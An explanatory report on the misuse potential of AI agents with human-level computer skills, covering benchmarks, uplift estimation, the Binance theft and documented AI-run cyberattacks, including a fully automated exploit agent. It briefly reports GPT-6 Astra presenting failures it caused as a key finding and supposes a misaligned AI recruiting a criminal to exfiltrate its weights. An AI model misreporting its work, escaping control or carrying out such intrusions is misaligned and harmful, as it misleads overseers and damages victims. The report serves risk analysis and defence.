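# Misuse of AI systems with human-level computer skills: cyberattacks, fraud and intimidation

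## What human-level capability on computer-based tasks means

A general-purpose AI system is a computer program that can do many kinds of task, such as writing letters, programming, searching the web or filling in forms. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers now train such systems to operate a computer much as an office worker does, and on some tests they outperform people. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Cyberattacks, fraud and intimidation consist largely of work at a computer, so how much misuse these systems make possible depends first on how well they do that work, which varies a great deal by task.

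### Models, agents and access

Every such system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) that a developer adjusts by training on text, images and other data. By itself, a model only turns input into output. It can act on a computer once someone adds a scaffold, the code and instructions that pass its output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, feed back the result and prompt it for the next step. An agent is an AI system that works this way over many steps towards a goal.

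People access AI models in two ways. A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or a partner, who can monitor how customers use it and cut them off. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot shut off downloaded copies.

A model's abilities may differ from what a given customer can get out of it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Most published test scores measure ability under favourable conditions, with a good scaffold and a generous budget.

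### The definition and its neighbours

A system is at human level on computer-based tasks if it does most cognitive work that needs only a computer about as well as a skilled person, meaning someone who does that sort of work for a living and is neither a beginner nor the best in the world. The system may still do some of this work less well, and it doesn't need physical abilities, such as being able to carry a parcel or plug in a cable. The definition doesn't cover speed or price, so a system that only matches a professional in quality may be much faster and cheaper.

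Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something more demanding, though definitions vary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm. The plan is designed for "Exceptional AGI", a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The definition of a human-level system also leaves out physical work, but it only requires the system to keep up with an ordinary skilled person.

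Superintelligence is a higher level of capability, well beyond the best people at nearly everything, and Shah and colleagues leave its novel risks to future work. A system that is superhuman at only one thing does not count as human-level in the sense used here. For example, AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Shah and colleagues rate its understanding of proteins far above any human's, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as booking a flight.

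Public statements about human-level capability are less precise. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the company's Astra model feels fully human-level at operating a computer, according to *奥特曼播客曝猛料*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. His remark is about operating the computer, and a person can use a spreadsheet with ease and still be a poor accountant. The management scholar Ethan Mollick came closer to the difficulty when he called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", which suggests that its abilities are uneven across tasks (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

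### Short tasks at the desktop

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of computer operation. It contains 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications, some of them spanning several programs. After each attempt, a script checks the state of the computer to see whether the agent succeeded. People completed about 72% of the tasks, while the best model at the time completed 12%.

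In July 2025 the OSWorld team repaired faulty tasks and renamed the test OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the team's official results through early August 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, the highest score for a general model. The human figure dates from before the repairs, so the comparison is a little rough, but the repairs are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 14 points. The best systems have passed the human baseline on short, well-defined desktop tasks.

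The same results show how much a model's score depends on the set-up in which it is tested. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 72.1% by itself and 81.5% inside a scaffold from the company Pointer, which also lets it act by writing code. An older model, Sonnet 4.5, scores 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps per task and 62.9% with a limit of 100. Holo3, a specialised model that H Company trained to operate computers and little else, scores 80.4%. The highest score, 90.2%, belongs to an agentic framework, the OSWorld team's term for a scaffold that organises one or more models into a structured workflow.

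### Long tasks

Most OSWorld tasks take a few minutes. In June 2026, Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong released a much harder successor. Their paper, *OSWorld2.0*, describes 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. They include submitting a reimbursement claim in an expenses system and filling in a visa form for an exchange student. One of Anthropic's models needed an average of 318 tool calls per workflow, compared with about 30 per task on the original OSWorld.

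Results on OSWorld 2.0 are reported as a full score and a partial score. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. The full score, as the research group Epoch AI explains, counts only tasks where the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, mistook the partial score for the full score and reported that an agent named Sai could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human help, when its full score was 28%.

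The figures below come from *OSWorld 2.0*, a results page by Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark, and from Steel's public leaderboard, which lists who ran each test.

| System | Tasks fully done | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Best result at the June 2026 launch (Snorkel AI) |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular's own run (Steel) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Maximum effort (Snorkel AI) |
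| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's own run, with modified tasks and grading (Steel) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Maximum effort, highest full score listed in early December 2026 (Snorkel AI) |

Snorkel AI lists two scores for Opus 5 at the same setting, 13 points apart, and doesn't explain the difference. Steel warns that the benchmark has two releases with different tasks and grading, which may be why the scores differ. The newest full score is therefore somewhere between 31% and 44%, up from 21% half a year earlier.

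In the last row, Opus 5 completed 44.3% of the tasks and passed an average of 77.7% of the checkpoints, so it passed about 60% of the checkpoints on the tasks it failed. If it had an independent 77.7% chance of passing each checkpoint, it would have completed only about one task in a thousand. The checkpoints it failed must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, which it got partly through, while it completed others from start to finish.

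*OSWorld2.0* reports that agents failed because they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. It attributes little of the failure to difficulty using windows and menus. Snorkel AI reports that the leading agents complete almost none of the longest workflows, however many steps they may take.

### Paid work

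Whether a client would accept the work is a stricter test than whether a script finds the right files in the right place. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, applies the stricter test to 240 projects that freelancers had sold on Upwork. The freelancers reported an average of 29 hours per project, and clients paid about $600 (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). Human judges compare the AI agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

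When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of the rise is due to better conditions. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, compared with one hour for the first agents, and a second agent criticised their drafts. Better conditions can't explain all of the rise, because an earlier model, Opus 4.5, also had a much longer time limit and scored only about 4%.

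The 16% score on the Remote Labor Index doesn't quite represent remote work in general. The index includes only projects that judges could assess by eye or ear, so it leans towards animation, product design, architecture and music. Another test, OpenAI's GDPval, consists mostly of research and writing tasks from 44 occupations, which take professionals about seven hours on average. Brand and Burnham report that in February 2026, experts rated the best model's work on GDPval as good as or better than a professional's 74% of the time, when the top score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. GDPval gives the agent a clean, self-contained brief, which raises its score, but a gap that wide also reflects the kinds of work involved.

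How hard a task is for a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as the hours a person would need rise. Agents take minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. This seems to contradict OSWorld 2.0, where agents do worse on longer tasks. This is most likely because OSWorld 2.0 compares workflows of broadly one type, so a longer task mostly means more to keep track of, while the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require such different skills that length has little effect on success.

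In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard staff apply to colleagues. The best models, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but staff would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a human had submitted it.

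In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit for the models under test too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A junior researcher might set the limit too low, but people who present such failures as findings lose their colleagues' trust. One task had already been dropped from the test, a basic chart that Fable 5.1 gets right on the first attempt most of the time and that Epoch now partly automates. In November, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of capability.

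### A profile of abilities

Fable 5.2, which fell short as an Epoch employee, solved two open problems in black hole physics before its release. It also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Few professional mathematicians could come close to that score. The leading models also have different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, ranks Astra first in mathematics but behind Fable 5.1 at building software.

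Human-level ability is better described separately for each kind of work, because a single yes or no leaves out most of what the tests found. Today's best systems outperform experts at some tasks, roughly match professionals at many written ones, and do worse than an ordinary employee wherever the work depends on judgement or on keeping track of a changing situation. By the definition given earlier, they clearly qualify as human-level for many computer-based tasks. Whether they qualify for most depends on how one counts tasks, and the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's results are good reasons to doubt it.

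For misuse, an AI's particular strengths and weaknesses matter more than its average ability. An employer who wants to replace a worker needs the whole job done, but an offender can keep the parts that call for judgement and hand over the rest. Brand and Burnham expect honest professionals to use these systems in the same way, with the person planning, delegating and checking while the AI carries out the task. An offender may also have lower standards. In one freelance project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. The work failed the client, who needed the model, though the picture alone might have been enough for a swindler.

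Reliability also matters differently for misuse. A system that completes 44% of its tasks is no use to a company that needs it to work unattended, but it may suit someone who can try many times and needs to succeed only once. Because failures cluster, though, retrying gains little on the kinds of task a system is bad at, and in crime a failed attempt can alert the victim. Volume is a more dependable advantage than repeated attempts. Shah and colleagues point out that merely automating what people can already do, at far larger scale and speed, could produce results beyond anything people accomplish. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation, less than half a person's median time, though on a subset of the tasks.

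The gaps in the profile can also protect people. An agent that loses track of constraints and misses new information that arrives midway will struggle with a long intrusion into a guarded network, or with a deception in which the victim asks unexpected questions, unless a person steers it. How much a system helps an offender therefore depends on which tasks the crime requires and which of those the offender could not already do. Tests of hacking skill measure one part of the profile directly. Much fraud and intimidation relies on more ordinary abilities, such as writing persuasively, looking people up and keeping many conversations going at once, which neither OSWorld nor the Remote Labor Index was designed to measure.

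## What misuse potential is, and the argument that it is high

### Misuse and other sources of harm

Misuse differs from other harm involving AI in that a person intends it. Having an agent write and send fake invoices is misuse, while an agent paying a genuine invoice twice is an error. The distinction matters because a developer can refuse, monitor or shut out a hostile user, while careful testing does more to prevent errors.

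Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse from three other sources of harm. A mistake is harm that neither the user nor the system foresaw. In their example, an agent running a power grid doesn't know that a line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intentions, in a very broad sense of "knowingly". Structural risks come from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting. If people gradually stopped trusting anything they read online because machines had written so much of it, there would be no single culprit, and changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented it.

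Some cases combine misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own parameters. They also count harm as misuse only if it goes against the developer's wishes. That condition suits a company planning its own safeguards, but it would exclude fraud by a criminal gang that builds its own model for that purpose, even though the victims suffer the same harm.

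Biological misuse is a separate subject because making a weapon from a pathogen takes laboratory work, which a system confined to a computer cannot do.

### A theft that used the victim's own AI

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of Binance's own AI systems among other tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer who worked on the exchange's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

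In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. They interviewed him several times for a job at a company that didn't exist, including on a video call with its supposed chief executive, and then sent him a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they began emptying the wallets.

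The theft counts as misuse even though the AI system belonged to the victim, because people who meant to do harm used the system to do it. The ownership does matter for prevention, since the attackers never had to sign up with an AI company that might have turned them away. Binance decided what its tool could reach and whose instructions it would follow.

How much the AI contributed is much less clear. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hijacked tool was the only new element. He says of the other steps, "None of it required a model." Segal's company sells software that looks for suspicious activity on video calls, so he has a commercial interest in fake interviews, but his list of conventional steps matches Binance's account.

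The attackers could have used a model even though the steps didn't require one. Constantin notes that security experts have warned that North Korean groups may be using AI in cryptocurrency thefts. (The FBI blames such a group for this theft, and North Korea denies it.) The only relevant evidence of the attackers' own methods suggests that they didn't use AI. Elliptic, a firm that tracks cryptocurrency, followed the stolen money through 12,000 wallets and found no evidence that AI agents were making the decisions, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026).

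Even the step that involved AI may have been possible without it. By then the attackers had been at work for more than four months and controlled an engineer's computer, so they might have reached his colleagues some other way. The $6.3 billion is the loss from the crime, and AI could have made possible anything from none of it to all of it.

### Potential, capability and past misuse

Misuse potential is how much more harm malicious people could do with a system than without it, given who can get it and what defences exist. The total damage from crimes involving AI doesn't measure this, because it can include damage that the criminals could have done without AI.

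Misuse potential depends on what a model can do, how easily offenders can use those abilities, and how well their targets are protected. A model that is excellent at finding flaws in banking software, but which only vetted security teams can use, may have less misuse potential than a weaker model that anyone can download. The approach of Shah and colleagues assesses capability and access separately. Developers first test whether a model has a dangerous ability when nothing restrains it. If it does, they add safeguards and test how hard it is to get past them and use the ability. The plan also includes measures outside the model, such as repairing flaws in critical infrastructure quickly, so that an offender with full access would still achieve little. Misuse potential can therefore fall without any change to the model. It can also rise suddenly if someone leaks the model's parameters.

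Past misuse is an imperfect guide to potential misuse, and can make it look higher or lower than it is. Reports overstate the role of AI when offenders used it for something they could easily have done themselves, and understate it when victims keep quiet. Segal points out that an employee who suspects a job interview has infected their work laptop would have to admit to job hunting in order to report it. Offenders may also be slow to adopt a tool that would help them.

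For the most severe harms, waiting for a record of misuse is a bad plan. Developers have to prepare safeguards before there is clear evidence of the abilities that would make them necessary, a problem Shah and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. But nobody can check an estimate of potential directly against events, so it is easy to exaggerate. A useful estimate needs a threat model that states who would cause which harm, by what steps, and what now stops them, so that critics can dispute particular steps.

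### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a given person achieves with an AI system than with the best alternative available to them. That alternative might be a search engine, a manual, ready-made criminal software or a hired accomplice. If a chatbot explains something that a web search would find in a minute, the uplift is close to zero, even if the answer looks alarming.

Uplift can take the form of speed, scale or depth. Speed means doing the same work in fewer hours. Scale means doing more of it at once, such as keeping up 500 conversations with possible victims instead of five. Depth means doing something the person could not do at all before.

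Which of these matters depends on the offender. Peter Slattery, who studies AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Kristin Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that AI lets people who lacked the skill do some kinds of hacking, and makes practised hackers quicker or more effective. Beginners mainly gain depth, which adds to the number of offenders, while experts gain speed and scale, which add to the number of attacks each one can make. A single average for both groups would hide this difference.

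Researchers usually measure uplift with an experiment in which some people have the AI system and others don't. Asking volunteers to commit a crime would be unethical, so researchers use a harmless substitute, such as finding a flaw they have planted in a practice program. In an invented example, they divide 80 people at random into two groups of 40. Everyone may use the internet, but only one group gets the AI system. If 10 people succeed without AI (25%) and 18 succeed with it (45%), the measured uplift is 20 percentage points.

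That looks like a large effect, but chance plays a big part in groups this small. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment, is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.104,

or 10.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side of the result, from roughly 0 to 40 points. The experiment is compatible with an AI system that makes almost no difference and with one that helps twice as much as it appeared to. Groups of 160 with the same success rates would narrow the interval to about 10 to 30 points.

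A small trial therefore provides little evidence whatever its result, and a finding of no statistically significant uplift is only weak evidence that the system is safe. Even a large trial of this kind mostly measures depth and speed. How someone performs on one practice task in an afternoon is little guide to what happens when an offender runs the same task a thousand times.

### From uplift to harm

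To get from uplift to harm, one needs to know how often people try and what happens when they succeed. A simple estimate multiplies four quantities:

expected loss = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × loss per success.

This is a version of what the risk-management standard ISO 31000 recommends. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard as advising organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, and to spend effort in proportion to expected harm. The figures below are invented.

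| Situation | Actors | Attempts each | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 10 | 2% | $50,000 | $1 million |
| With AI | 100 | 20 | 4% | $50,000 | $4 million |
| With AI and a new defence | 100 | 20 | 2% | $50,000 | $2 million |

In this example, 1,000 attempts without AI produce 20 successes and a loss of $1 million a period. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, from 2% to 4%, there are 80 successes and the loss rises to $4 million. A defence that then halves the chance of success reduces the loss to $2 million. The misuse potential, which is the loss AI adds, is $3 million a period without the defence and $1 million with it, although the AI system is equally capable in both cases. To bring the loss back to $1 million, the defence would have to cut the chance of success from 4% to 1%.

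The four quantities being multiplied affect each other. A large number of attempts can make victims warier and so lower the chance of success. Newcomers attracted by an easy tool may be worse at crime than the people already doing it. Averages also hide rare, enormous losses. The Binance theft alone cost as much as 126,000 successful crimes at $50,000 each, so for some kinds of crime it matters most whether AI makes one more theft of that size possible. Some harm also has no natural price, since a person who receives death threats may lose no money.

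### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting high misuse potential can be set out as four premises:

1. Cyberattacks, fraud and intimidation are mostly computer work that current AI systems can do.
2. A shortage of skilled labour is what now limits these crimes.
3. Offenders can get the systems in a form they can use.
4. Defenders do not gain as much from AI, or not as soon.

The argument depends on all four premises. For example, cheap labour doesn't increase a crime that isn't limited by labour, and attackers' gains cause no net damage if defenders gain as much at the same time. But each premise is a matter of degree and may be truer of one crime than another, since fraud against pensioners and intrusion into a bank are limited by very different things.

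Few people would dispute that these crimes happen largely at a computer. According to Slattery, experts worry about cyberattacks because AI is well suited to coding, recognising patterns and putting information together, while most modern infrastructure depends on software. The claim that AI systems can do the work is easier to dispute. A crime can fail at its weakest step, so a system that is good at nine steps out of ten may be no help if the tenth is the hard one. Agents still lose track of long tasks, and the Binance theft took five months and involved sustained deception of a particular person.

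The offender can supply the missing step, though, if a person of modest skill can manage it. Suppose an operation takes 100 hours of work and AI takes over 80 of them. The offender can then carry out five times as many operations, but is still limited by the 20 hours of work that each one requires. If the missing step is beyond the offender's ability, the increase is zero. Tests of whole operations against defenders who fight back would therefore be better evidence than tests of separate skills, as would case files that record which steps offenders actually handed over to AI.

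**Skilled labour.** The main objection is that crime has other limits. Thieves have to move stolen money without losing it, and many would-be offenders already have the skill but are afraid of arrest. If those are the real limits, extra labour changes little. The Binance theft gives this objection some support. Constantin reports that by 3 November, five days after the theft, around $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, about 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted. That is a serious obstacle, but it left the thieves with more than $3 billion.

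The objection is weaker for crimes that don't involve moving money, such as sabotage or threats meant only to frighten. Fear of arrest also does little to restrain people who work for a government that protects them. The premise would gain support if people with no previous skill began committing technically difficult crimes, or if the price of hiring a criminal specialist fell as AI improved. One anonymous expert quoted by Saeri and colleagues reports lower barriers to entry for cybercriminals and fraudsters, based on security tests of AI projects. The expert gives no figures, so this is an informed impression. If AI systems kept improving while the number of offences stayed flat, the most likely explanation would be that something other than labour was limiting crime.

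Developers of hosted models can monitor customers or vet them in advance, as Anthropic does for Mythos, and can train the models to refuse harmful requests. Offenders may therefore get much less capable help than published test scores suggest. Open-weight models weaken this objection where they are good enough for the crime, and a fraudster may need a much less capable model than an expert intruder does. The Binance attackers got around these controls another way, by using a system that was already inside the victim's network.

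The most informative evidence would compare what a determined outsider with a stated budget can get from a system as sold with what they can get from the same system without safeguards. Developers' failure to break their own safeguards is weaker evidence, because a real offender may try much harder. Shah and colleagues propose compensating for this by giving testers advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. They say such tests can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous ability, but concede that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

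Nearly all of these abilities are dual use, meaning they help defenders as well as attackers. A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the developer, who has the source code, can search before attackers do and can protect every customer with one fix. This is probably the most serious objection to the argument that misuse potential is high because, if it is right, harm need not rise even though attackers gain.

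How well defenders can keep up with attackers depends on the target. One expert on Saeri and colleagues' panel expects a rough equilibrium once all sides have the same tools, with damage that recurs but is survivable, much as people in earthquake zones learn to build and rebuild. Another thinks that organisations able to expand their defences as fast as the attacks grow have some chance, but that ordinary people will not. The second expert's point is strongest for fraud and intimidation, which often exploit a person's trust or fear, because a software update cannot fix either. Timing also matters, since defenders who take two years to catch up will suffer serious damage in the meantime.

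To judge whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, one would compare how long defenders take to install patches with how long attackers take to exploit a flaw. Total losses are a better measure than the number of attacks, because that number can rise steeply even while defences stop nearly all attacks.

### How experts rank the risks

The broadest survey of expert opinion on these risks is a study by Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, published in June 2026. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk.

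For each risk they knew about, panel members divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant harm such as more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They gave catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks an average probability of 21% (95% interval 15% to 27.5%) if organisations and governments took no new measures, and 12% with "pragmatic", or cost-effective, measures.

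The researchers also asked everyone on the panel to pick their three greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8%. That is more than twice the 12.5% each risk would have received if people had picked at random, though nearly three-quarters of the panel did not choose it.

The 21% figure is hard to apply to cyberattacks. The category combines them with autonomous, biological and nuclear weapons, and the study gives no separate estimate for them. Only the 84 of 272 experts who claimed relevant knowledge rated the category. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. But the panel finished its work before the large gains in agents' abilities during 2026, so the same people might give higher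 figures today.

Panel members also seem to have understood the threshold differently. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year ($100 billion spread over five years). Someone who adds up ordinary losses this way will consider catastrophe almost certain, while someone who imagines a single disaster may think it unlikely. The panel member also counted every attack that involves AI, including those that would have happened without it, so the comment is not an estimate of misuse potential.

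Fraud had its own category, which also included blackmail and humiliating or sexual images, so it covered part of what intimidation involves. The panel considered finance and insurance highly vulnerable to it. Yet fraud was not among the five risks with the highest average severity, or the five most often listed as a top concern. A scale that reserves its highest level for catastrophes may produce higher ratings for risks that bring to mind a single great disaster, whereas fraud usually spreads its damage over many victims. Counted as expected loss, a million thefts of $10,000 add up to $10 billion, considerably more than the Binance theft.

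## Cyberattacks

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system without permission or to stop it from working. Attackers do nearly all of this work on a computer, so published cases are a fairly direct test of the first premise, that current AI systems can do the work. They also provide less direct evidence about the second premise, that a shortage of skilled labour is what limits these crimes.

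### The stages of an attack

Most intrusions follow the same course. The attackers begin with reconnaissance, finding out what systems the target runs and who works there. They then prepare tools, such as malware (malicious software), a fake login page or an exploit (code that takes advantage of a particular flaw). To get in, they use the exploit or log in with passwords, digital keys or other credentials that they have stolen or tricked someone into revealing.

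Attackers rarely find what they want on the first computer they reach, so they move from one machine to the next and set up ways to return if someone locks them out. They then copy data, take money or cause damage. Criminals also have to turn what they took into income. In the Binance theft, the attackers got in through fake job interviews and moved through the network to reach the wallets.

Mistakes are much riskier for the attacker at some stages of a cyberattack than at others. Reconnaissance and preparation happen mostly out of the victim's sight. If a piece of malware doesn't work, the attacker loses only the time it takes to write another, and criminals can also buy malware ready-made. Inside a network, the attacker is on unfamiliar machines that defenders may be watching, and one clumsy step can reveal the intrusion. Evidence that AI can navigate a victim's network therefore matters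 more than evidence that it can write malicious code.

### Assistance, direction and autonomy

Cyberattacks differ in how much of the work AI does. In the simplest cases, a person runs the attack and asks a chatbot to write code or explain an error message. In others, a person directs an agent, picking the targets and deciding what to do next, while the agent carries out whole stages itself, such as searching a network and copying files. In an autonomous attack, a person sets a goal and the agent does most or all of the rest.

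Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some attackers used its Claude models as an engineering assistant, while others left groups of agents running for hours or days to break into several organisations at once. Even in the most automated cases, people were heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them.

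More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Autonomy mainly reduces the human work each attack takes, so targets that were not worth a skilled person's time become worth attacking.

### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

Autonomous attacks gained wide attention in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In operations Anthropic had reported a few months earlier, people still directed the work throughout.

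Outside experts had doubts. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* accepts that the hackers seem to have built a system that automated most of an intrusion, but raises questions about details the company left out. A press report in the AI Incident Database stresses how much human work the campaign still needed.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work is hard to interpret without knowing what the company counted. If it counted hours of skilled work, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. If it counted actions, the team may have saved much less work, because an agent can send thousands of trivial requests while a person makes the important decisions. People also had to build the system and check its results. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret.

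Anthropic could also see only what the attackers did with Claude, not the rest of their operation. The case is good evidence that an agent could carry out several stages of an intrusion under light direction. It is weaker evidence for Anthropic's broader claim that less experienced groups may now be able to mount attacks on this scale, because the attackers worked for a state.

### Two operations from 2026

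Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russia-linked group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

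The group used AI at every stage. Agents compiled lists of targets, set up and sent deceptive emails, ran commands on victims' machines and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A person chose each target, but some jobs, such as renewing stolen access, ran on a schedule with nobody involved. The group stole mail from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

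AI also helped the group keep its malware working. Security products recognise much malware by features found in earlier samples, so attackers normally have to spend time building a new tool once one is detected. The group's agents checked whether its tools had been detected and reworked those that had. Anthropic argues that this shifts the extra work back to defenders, at least in theory. The advantage is smaller against defenders who look for suspicious behaviour, such as someone suddenly copying a whole mailbox, because changing the malware doesn't hide that behaviour.

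A state intelligence service can hire skilled people, so AI probably added more to this group's speed and scale than to its abilities. The criminals in another of the report's cases may have gained more from AI. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it. One of them ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials developers had left in the code.

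Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker also copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which can open an account without its password, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of this work. In a separate break-in, getting from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems took roughly three hours.

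Anthropic reports that these operators often gave the AI a general goal and let it work out how the victim's systems were organised, which the operators didn't always understand. This is better evidence that the AI added to the operators' skills than the speed of the thefts is. But ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and the report doesn't compare what the same people achieved with and without AI.

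The attackers in the report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None of the cyberattacks involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so these cases don't show the most that AI could do for an attacker. The strongest models may be absent because their safeguards worked or because attackers had little need of them, and the cases don't show which.

### From directed to autonomous attacks

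In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by independent experts, concluded that AI could not yet run cyberattacks alone. This matched what was publicly known, since people had made the main decisions even in the Chinese espionage campaign. In April, Google's Sandra Joyce said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet common (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*).

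In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* disclosed the first attacker Google had found with a zero-day exploit that the company believes AI helped develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google discovered the exploit first and may have prevented the attack.

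Other cases showed how fast agents could work. Security Magazine describes an intrusion, also from May, that took less than an hour and ended with the theft of a database. In September, Google described attackers who had used agents to take over a cloud resource and then plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, all of this took less than six hours. Criminals have long used software to run such campaigns, so the speed of the planning and building is the more important change.

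eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that, as of September, Google had not yet observed a fully autonomous attack and still regarded agents as working under human direction.

By then, Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had published an analysis of a campaign that came close. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* recounts how a Chinese-speaking attacker sent an agent a single instruction and left it to work. When the agent judged that there were too few vulnerable copies of one product, it compared others by how widely organisations used them and how serious their flaws were, then switched to a more promising one. Researchers could follow its reasoning because the agent had accidentally exposed its own files.

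On 16 November, Google announced what its analysts believe to be the first cyberattack that AI ran with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system, which Google named exploit_agent. It watched for fixes to flaws in widely used software, worked out each flaw from the fix, wrote an exploit and used it on machines whose owners had not yet installed the update.

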